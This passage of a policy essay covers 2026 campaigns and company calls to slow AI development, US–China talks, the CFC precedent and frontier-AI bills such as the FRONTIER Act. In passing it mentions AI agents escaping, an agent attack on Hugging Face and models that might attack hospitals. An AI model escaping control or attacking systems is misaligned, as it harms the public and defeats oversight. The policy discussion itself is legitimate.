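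*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments on how one group's agenda and tactics affect support for a moderate group in the same movement. One experiment was on animal rights and the other on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. The description of the moderate group stayed the same throughout. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, but a radical agenda alone did not have this effect. The researchers attributed the increase to contrast, since the moderates looked less radical and participants identified with them more.

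Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group of people who missed the news, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments.

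If AI campaigners resemble these movements, their tactics will matter more than their demands. PauseAI wants a halt but marches peacefully, so it probably does little to make Amodei look moderate. Pull The Plug, a British group of about 300 members, disrupts industry events and would do more to make him look moderate. PauseAI could also benefit from the comparison.

PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, doesn't want that kind of help. In Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a republished Guardian report, he called direct action "extremely counterproductive", and he expects the companies to use such action to turn the public against the whole movement. Some evidence also supports him. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement behind them. So the benefit to moderates depends on whether people can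 distinguish them from the radical groups.

People often can't tell apart the different groups that want to slow AI down, or don't try to. After an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April, peaceful groups had to answer questions about it. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, said it was easy to conflate people who want regulation or a pause with those who would destroy the technology by force. Some opponents of a pause also group the companies with the campaigners. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* says AI's biggest supporters and critics now agree that companies must stop pushing the frontier. A reader who believes this sees no contrast between Amodei and a PauseAI marcher, so neither makes the other look more reasonable or more extreme.

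These studies also examine how the presence of radicals affects moderates. In 2026 the radicals were there first, and the companies arrived later with a milder demand. The contrast might hurt the radicals, but to find out, researchers would need to describe PauseAI's demand to two groups of people and tell only one group about Amodei's.

### What campaigners did after the calls

Campaigners' allies in Congress continued to push for more than a slowdown. The day Amodei published his September essay, Senator Sanders, who wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence, wrote, "That's a start, but it's not enough" (NDTV, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna asked Amodei whether he agreed with Coxon that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Alaska Native News' *‘Hit the Brakes’*. Khanna also wanted a ban on self-improving AI, and liability and criminal penalties for developers. When Amodei published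 his outline for legislation in November, Representative Casar, Sanders's partner on the superintelligence bill, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

Protest organizers treated the calls as useful but insufficient. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race was thankful for "some pushes from politicians and the labs CEOs themselves", but told KTVU (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, that a groundswell of public support was still necessary. WeMove Europe argues in its petition for a temporary pause, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), that politicians should listen because the people building AI have themselves asked governments to slow the race. Irreplaceable displayed quotations from Amodei, Altman and Hubinger above its demand for a freeze. These examples are good evidence that the calls gave campaigners better material, but they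 don't show that it persuaded anybody.

The calls put off some potential allies on the left. In the American Prospect article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the companies' heavy spending might be the real reason for a slowdown, and asked why anyone should panic when existing laws were available. A Democrat who accepts this could enforce those laws against the companies without supporting any new limit on frontier models.

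PauseAI has published the most useful recruitment figures. Its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation, nearly 14 times the rate before the attack. The employees' letter came out less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so any volunteers it recruited were probably part of the first, much smaller increase. Amodei's September essay may have contributed to the 681, but it was published on the Saturday of that week, when PauseAI had already had four days of publicity from Coxon.

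Attendance at protests grew less clearly. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that a PauseAI protest in London drew a few dozen people in the summer of 2025 and that about 300 joined a march there in February 2026. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that PauseAI's British branch again drew hundreds in November. Attendance therefore grew most clearly before the companies' first call.

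Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports about two dozen protesters on September 17, five days after Amodei's essay. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that about two dozen people also stood outside OpenAI's office for Irreplaceable's walkout on October 20, although activists held rallies across 50 cities and campuses that day. Many more people signed up or read about the danger than were willing to protest on a weekday morning.

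Coxon also seems to have recruited more legislators than any executive did. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* described dozens of lawmakers promoting new proposals before Amodei published his September essay. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and that it included legislators who were not usually very active in debates about AI. Promoting a proposal is a much smaller commitment than voting for a pause, but campaigners had many more congressional offices to approach than in August.

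### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks campaigners concerned about catastrophe should be wary of this attention. He gave his reasons in three essays before Anthropic's June post. He was criticizing campaigners, but his argument applies to anyone who makes AI risk a mass political issue, including a chief executive.

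In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that safety campaigners could not attract a large following with complicated arguments about losing control of AI, and would have to appeal to people's anger about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. He also argued that a mass movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, while useful safety policy keeps changing. His example is a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which would be unworkable as a demand today. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths to see whether they should move on from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expected such a movement to drift towards the issues that had attracted its members.

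He also worried that well-funded organizing could discredit the public support that already existed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht thought senators did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If organizers with wealthy backers were behind the next wave of phone calls, he argued, opponents could dismiss all public concern as astroturf, an organized campaign posing as a spontaneous one. A conservative blog has since made that accusation in the headline of Eastman (2026), *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Pull The Plug's organizers say that their anonymous funder works in the AI industry, which such critics can cite as evidence.

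By the end of March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on building data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expected the proposal to fail because its supporters came from the populist left and right, a combination distrusted by the moderates who decide close votes. Moderates could even condemn it to show that they were not against technology.

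Leicht was more worried that a version of the moratorium might pass. Groups concerned about jobs, wealth and the environment have far more supporters than groups concerned about catastrophe, so they would win the arguments over its details. Congress might restrict what companies sell to the public and leave their internal research alone. It would also rush to pass something before an election and put off negotiating a treaty. Chips, investment and researchers would then move to countries without a moratorium, some of them authoritarian, and the United States would have less influence over the technology. Leicht therefore thought a partial pause could be worse than none.

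In April, Leicht's *Seductive Salience* extended the argument to politicians. When voters start to care about an issue, politicians look for ways to connect it to causes they already have. Sanders connects AI with corporate power, and Senator Josh Hawley connects it with his campaign against big technology companies. Their proposals will then depend more on voters' mood about prices and jobs than on whether a policy would prevent an accident. Leicht would prefer experts and companies to agree on frontier safety rules while few people are paying attention. This runs against the claim, based on Culpepper's work, that attention weakens lobbyists. Both can be true, since attention could make a law more likely but less precise.

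Amodei has followed part of Leicht's advice. Leicht wanted the industry to compromise early, before angry voters forced something worse on it. He also favoured independent assessment of frontier models, which Amodei has asked Congress to require. But Amodei made his case in public essays about catastrophe, and Leicht would have preferred a quieter approach.

### How the argument has held up

Supporters of a pause reply that Leicht's argument holds only in a narrow range of outcomes, where campaigners are strong enough to popularize a pause but too weak to influence what it contains. They expect a movement against AI to grow whether or not they join it, so they would rather join and steer it. They also point out that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, which would partly address the problem of development moving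 abroad. They ask what Leicht would do if his independent assessors found that a model was too dangerous to build.

Leicht replied that he also expects the movement to happen. He thinks campaigners could easily have enough influence to damage the reputation of their own concern, but not enough to add a demand as burdensome as a treaty. He also thinks an export ban does not deal with chips already abroad or supply chains that move over time.

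Events since his essays have gone against two of his predictions. He wrote in March that a radical wing could not help moderates because there were no friendly moderates, only Democrats who called the moratorium "idiocy". By the end of July there were friendly moderates, as members of both parties had introduced milder bills on the same danger. One of them, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That provision also partly answers the question about a model too dangerous to build. The July attack, rather than the radical flank effect, probably led to the milder bills.

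He also expected moderates to borrow the popular language about jobs and leave out catastrophe, but in September they did the reverse. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's warning "scary stuff" on a daytime talk show, and he and Senator Amy Klobuchar hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risks. Sanders, a leading populist, also moved closer to the safety campaigners' concern, from demanding a moratorium on data centres in March to demanding a ban on superintelligence in September. His shift supports the campaigners' claim that they can steer populists, though the July attack may have caused it instead.

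Leicht's main argument is about the details of a law that Congress passes under pressure, but Congress had not passed such a law. He is still right that a pause in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, but, as his critics rightly say, that is no reason to avoid the subject now that Congress is already discussing it.

### Data centres and loss of control

The risk that other grievances will take over depends on how far they differ from the companies' warnings, and they differ widely. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, communities protesting against a data centre and researchers who study the consequences of superhuman AI. The local campaigns may also be larger. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity that opposes data centres in the countryside, said its supporter list had grown from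 400 to 4,000. When Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, handed out leaflets at a London tube station, he met people worried about sloppy work and declining thinking skills in schools. The people who talked to him about AI killing everyone were mostly young.

The calls and incidents can still bring people into a shared campaign. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender in London, joined Pull The Plug after the July attack and Coxon's warning of extinction. Yet the group's advertisement for its December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed complaints about surveillance, misinformation, copyright and the environment, and did not mention losing control of AI. Irreplaceable's walkout likewise combined fear for people's lives with anger about careers, privacy and "our backyards", and its partners included Stop the AI Race, a nurses' union and Food & Water Watch.

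A combined slogan is easier than a combined law, because most measures address only some of these concerns.

| Measure | Neighbours of data centres | Workers afraid for their jobs | People afraid of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing permission for one data centre | Helps there | No effect | Almost no effect, since the company can build elsewhere |
| National moratorium on new data centres | Helps | May slow job losses | Slows US development, but existing and foreign sites remain |
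| Mandatory testing of frontier models | No effect | No effect | Helps if the tests detect the danger |
| Limits on how fast models improve | Little effect | May slow job losses | Helps |
| Pause on more capable models | May reduce demand for new sites | Current models can still replace workers | Helps while it lasts |

*The likely effect of each measure if the government enforces it.*

The measures that AI companies ask for do the least for people who live near data centres. A developer that delays its next model by six weeks still needs electricity to serve its customers, and slowing the rate at which models improve doesn't limit how many data centres the company builds. Amodei regards the hostility to data centres as misdirected, so a campaigner who quotes him at a planning meeting is using his words against something his company needs. The companies' calls help pause campaigners and opponents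 of data centres recruit together, but the two groups compete once legislators have to choose a bill.

Some advocates think the groups could agree on more than this. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes that they unite against the concentration of power, which people can oppose for different reasons, and that safety advocates look for allies at town halls, unions and churches. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Rules on who may own or control the most powerful systems might appeal to all these groups, but the groups would need to agree on a text.

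Adding economic grievances may not recruit as many active supporters as these advocates hope. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries on competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less likely to take political action and less willing to support extreme petitions. Following Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to talk about jobs could therefore raise concern but still leave a campaign for a freeze with fewer signatures.

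Local anger can help get frontier rules passed even without a shared bill. Leicht dislikes populism but would use the threat of a harsher law to push companies towards compromise. A company that fears a moratorium on data centres has a reason to accept mandatory testing, which moderates can offer as the sensible alternative. The protesters would then have helped produce a binding rule on advanced AI without stopping the data centre next to their homes.

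## Whether asking for a worldwide agreement speeds or delays national law

Leicht notes that a pause in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. American officials often give the same reason for not slowing AI at all. The companies seem to accept this point in several of their calls, including Favaro and Clark's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did. The employees who signed the July letter argued that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A legislator could take this as a reason to seek an agreement with China or to do nothing until one exists.

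### Why a lone slowdown is costly

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard problem in game theory in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two countries that are equally advanced in AI might each have to choose between racing and slowing down.

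| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Invented values, where higher is better. A's result comes first in each pair.*

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. The table also applies to two companies.

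Verification makes cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheating, early enough that the other country resumes racing and both get 1. A country that cheats while the other complies then gets 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it would get by complying too. With these numbers, inspectors need to catch just over a third of cheating. But a country that complies while the other cheats gets 0.5 on average, so each will comply only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

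The result depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. People who believe the companies' warnings should doubt that number, since the winner might lose control of what it has built. If this danger lowers the payoff to 2, A does better to slow down whenever B does, even without inspectors. But A still gets 0 if it slows down and B races, so neither country would want to go first. Officials who think the danger is remote will see a much harder problem than officials who think it is likely.

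### Waiting for a treaty

The same reasoning can keep a legislature waiting. Suppose members of Congress think a speed limit on American developers would do good if China had one too, but harm if it didn't. Each year they vote against the limit and promise to reconsider once there is a treaty. If the chance of a treaty is 5% a year, there is about a 60% chance that they will still be waiting after ten years, though they could defend each vote. Senator Cornyn's reply to Amodei, that the developers' competitors won't slow down, is a short version of this argument.

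A company also risks little by promising to slow down only if everyone else does. If slowing down would cost it $10 billion and there is a 2% chance that every serious rival agrees, the expected cost of the promise is $200 million, and the company gets credit for it immediately.

Critics have given reasons to think the chance is low. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, responded to Anthropic's June post by repeating its earlier argument that a moratorium would need the cooperation of every government and every computer company. Each would have a strong incentive to defect, and the others could not force a powerful government to comply even if they caught it cheating. Better inspection would not solve that problem. The group had tried to help set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that getting rival states to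 commit was harder than knowing what to do.

Muhammad Amir, an international relations researcher, makes a similar case in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. He thinks nuclear arms control is a good template for AI rules but a poor one for enforcing them, because inspectors can examine a centrifuge plant much more easily than an AI model. The blog Continuations replies that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either, and still built a verification system. This is a good answer to anyone who says distrust makes agreement impossible, but a weaker one to Amir, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

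The charge of asking for the impossible applies best to Favaro and Clark's conditional offer, and does not apply to Amodei's requests for national law, which need no foreign government's consent. The signatories of the July letter could reply that they asked for the tools that would make the condition easier to meet. A fairer test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports measures a country can take before China agrees to anything.

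### What a country can do first

Amir recommends restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do. He has in mind crisis hotlines and human control over lethal weapons, but his criterion is also useful for national AI laws. Incident reporting easily meets it, since the US government gains from hearing that an American company's agents have escaped even if China never reports anything. A quick audit probably meets it too. A two-week audit shortens a developer's lead by two weeks, but it may find a model that would otherwise attack American hospitals. The China objection is a serious one against limits on how fast models improve, and Congress could leave those until last or make them depend on what China does.

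A country also needs some of these laws before it can make an international deal. To prove that American developers had slowed down, the US government would have to know how much computing power each was using to train new models. Without a legal right to that information, its negotiators would be promising a slowdown that the government could not verify.

Even a US-China hotline for AI accidents would depend on national rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. A legislature that waits for a treaty before passing reporting rules therefore makes the treaty less likely.

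The Trump administration has started setting up voluntary national testing. According to the Internet Governance Project, an executive order issued two days before Anthropic's June post told agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models. Developers can then give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also refuse, so this is not a binding rule, but the administration did not need an agreement with China to introduce it.

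OpenAI's record on these early measures is mixed. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the company said it was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, which governments had yet to require. In the same article, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts. Massachusetts can require audits without China's agreement, so the difficulty of reaching a worldwide agreement cannot excuse opposing an audit law there.

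### How Washington and Beijing answered

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, according to Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." After Amodei's essay, Trump told reporters that he wanted to preserve America's lead over China in AI. Both men were responding to the idea of the United States slowing down alone. Their objection applies to the second step of Amodei's plan, which companies in democratic countries would take before China had agreed to anything, but not to an offer to slow down if China does.

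On September 23, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. The council can adopt resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. The briefing could therefore draw attention to the danger without bringing either country much closer to binding rules.

The American government had rejected international AI rules before any of the 2026 calls. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Trump has since declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Officials who hold this position can now also quote the companies'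 statement that slowing down alone does not work.

China's government also dismissed the calls as coming from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had given him some grounds for the complaint. His September essay warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and The Decoder also saw Cold War logic in his June plan for democracies to deny chips to their adversaries.

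Amodei may have felt that he had to write this way. An American official is more likely to consider a slowdown if the person proposing it is obviously worried about China, but a Chinese official reading the same essay will suspect a plan to keep China behind. Under the chip controls Amodei wants, China would be slowing down while the United States kept the better hardware. He would probably have to offer China something on chips to get a full pause, the highest level of cooperation in his plan.

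### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The two governments began to discuss AI anyway. They held their first session in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI".

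The announcement came two weeks after Amodei's essay, which is only weak evidence that he influenced it. The July attack on Hugging Face was a more obvious reason to want such a channel, and Triolo thought an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for using it.

Progress since then has been modest. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

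Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead. VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for November 27.

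None of these agreements limits what a developer in either country may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results in September might already be close to the most the two countries' relations allow.

The talks may still have made national rules slightly easier to defend. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Two months earlier, Trump had said that AI needed no guardrail except a smart president. He ruled out anything that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", so he may have meant only very light rules, but he did not use the talks as a reason to delay national rules.

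Some people want governments to move faster. On November 24, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system, which each government would have to enforce at home. At least one legislator, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, treated another warning from inside the industry as a reason to act without a treaty. She responded to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, by demanding that Congress pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and wrote that "it can't wait until 2027."

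### DuPont and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1988

DuPont's support for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the best-known case of a company asking for a worldwide agreement on its own product. Manufacturers used these chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health, but disputed the evidence for years.

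The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 without waiting for a treaty. Two years later the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on the remaining uses. An industry alliance that included DuPont objected that the science was uncertain and that American rules would hurt American companies while foreign ones carried on. The agency let the proposal lapse under President Reagan. The alliance's second objection, which is much like the China objection, helped to delay national law for most of the 1980s.

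In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. A year later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its position. The company cited new scientific projections. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasize the profit it expected from substitutes. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), doubts the popular story that DuPont already had substitutes ready. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that American producers feared their government would regulate them while their foreign competitors went unregulated. To settle an environmental group's lawsuit, the EPA had agreed to decide on new rules by November 1987.

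The timing fits Benedick's explanation well. DuPont asked for worldwide limits when national ones were likely, and a treaty would at least cover its foreign competitors too. New scientific evidence better explains DuPont's later decision to phase out CFCs. In early March 1988 the company refused a request from three senators to stop making them. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced the phase-out.

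Several things made an agreement on CFCs easier than one on AI would be:

- CFCs were only about 2% of DuPont's sales, while frontier models are most of what Anthropic sells.
- Chemists could develop substitutes that did the same job. A company that gives up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell.
- Governments could count the tonnes that each factory produced, and scientists could measure the ozone layer.
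- CFCs gave no country a decisive military advantage.
- The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and gave developing countries ten more years to comply.
- American companies faced a deadline for national rules if the negotiations failed.

Fewer countries can build the most capable AI models than could make CFCs, which is one advantage for an AI agreement. Congress can't make AI less useful to armies, but it could set a deadline like the EPA's by passing limits on frontier models that take effect on a fixed date unless an international agreement replaces them. Companies that say they would slow down if everyone did would then have a strong reason to help negotiate the agreement.

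## What happened to bills in Congress and the states

Congress set no such deadline in 2026. By early December it had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, while California, New York and Illinois each had one. California and New York acted before any company called for a slowdown that year, so counting laws is a poor way to judge the calls' effect. A better way is to compare the texts and dates of the bills with what the companies asked for, starting with the previous time they asked for regulation.

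### From the 2023 pause letter to New York's RAISE Act

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories would not pause voluntarily. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license the most capable models and take licences away from developers that broke safety standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework that September, after seven companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House. The framework never became law.

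President Biden went further in October 2023, using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations in total. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. Most American bills on frontier AI have used the same threshold since.

In 2024, California's Senate Bill 1047, by Scott Wiener, tested whether AI companies that had asked for regulation would support a specific bill. It covered models above a set threshold of computing power that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and outside audits. The state could have sued them if their carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August legislators softened the bill, partly to meet objections from Anthropic.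 They dropped a proposed state regulator and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred.

Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign. He vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

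OpenAI's position was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. But no licensing bill was close to a vote in Congress, so the realistic alternative to SB 1047 was no law. The employees who wrote to Newsom had also asked for something a politician could clearly grant or refuse. The July 2026 letter had about ten times as many signatures as theirs but named no bill.

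After the veto, legislators proposed less demanding bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several states had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Wiener's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It requires no audits and creates no special liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", as quoted by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) in a letter against overriding state laws.

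New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was weakened more before it became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition, brought the text close to that of California's law and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

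CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found the same pattern more widely: the strictest bills failed, and modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. The companies' lobbying may explain this, or governors worried about losing the industry might have resisted strict bills anyway. Either way, a company that had already published a safety framework lost little by endorsing a law that required one.

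### The measures of 2026

The main bills of 2026 range from new rules for auditors to a ban. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the three federal bills in the table.

| Measure | What companies would have to do | Penalties | Federal preemption | Company positions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315* | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, hire outside auditors | – | No | Anthropic endorsed it | Signed July 6 |
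| California SB 813* | Nothing compulsory; developers could seek certification in return for some legal protection | None for staying out | No | – | – |
| California AB 1405* | Nothing directly; AI auditors would have to register with the state | – | No | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act* | Publish frameworks and model reports, report incidents, undergo audits, obey emergency orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Yes | Two technology trade groups backed the June draft | In House committees, under revision |
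| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut models down, and obey shutdown orders after certain catastrophic incidents | – | – | – | Introduced July 23, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Release no superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists | – | – | Amodei considers a pause undesirable | Introduced in September, not passed |

*An asterisk marks a measure whose text, or an earlier version of it, existed before Anthropic's post of June 4. The California rows describe the bills as introduced in 2025. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.*

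Four of the six measures existed in some form before the first call. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), analysts at the law firm DLA Piper noticed that a federal draft released on June 4 drew on Illinois's text as well as California's and New York's. That draft, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, came out on the same day as Anthropic's post, but its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had negotiated it for months. The kill-switch bill came after Anthropic's post and five days before the employees' letter. Only the Sanders–Casar ban came after the letter, and it goes far beyond what the signatories asked for.

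As introduced, California's SB 813 offered developers a defence in some lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified them, and AB 1405 regulated auditors. Neither bill would have required developers to test their models, and a company could endorse both without accepting a new duty. Illinois went further by making audits compulsory, and Anthropic was the first major AI company to support that bill, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

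The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the federal bills. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties, each adding to the one below:

- Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also has to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
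- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer has to let a government-licensed assessor judge continuously whether its safeguards are adequate.

Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who may suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the secretary can renew a final order after a new finding. Anyone who wilfully defies an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

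This is close to what Amodei requested in June, when he called for outside tests and a government power to block releases. He may have influenced the bill. Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, did not list an emergency power among the June draft's noteworthy safety provisions in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), but the bill had one by late July. The Commerce Department's June order cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models is a likelier cause of the change. Bullock complained that officials had improvised, using powers never designed for AI and giving the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act gives developers a hearing and makes its own procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. That clause looks much more like a response to the June order than to Amodei's essay, which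 asked for more government power.

Supporters of "testing" might miss some of the bill's weaknesses. It treats a model as acceptably safe if it has enough protection for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. By that standard, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage would be acceptable in a model expected to bring $2 billion in benefits, because the average loss is $1 billion. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, objected that companies eager to release a model would make this judgment themselves. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

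The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold to exempt models that have become routine, but not lower it to cover smaller models that become dangerous through more efficient training. Critics of SB 1047 had warned that a fixed threshold could miss such models, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

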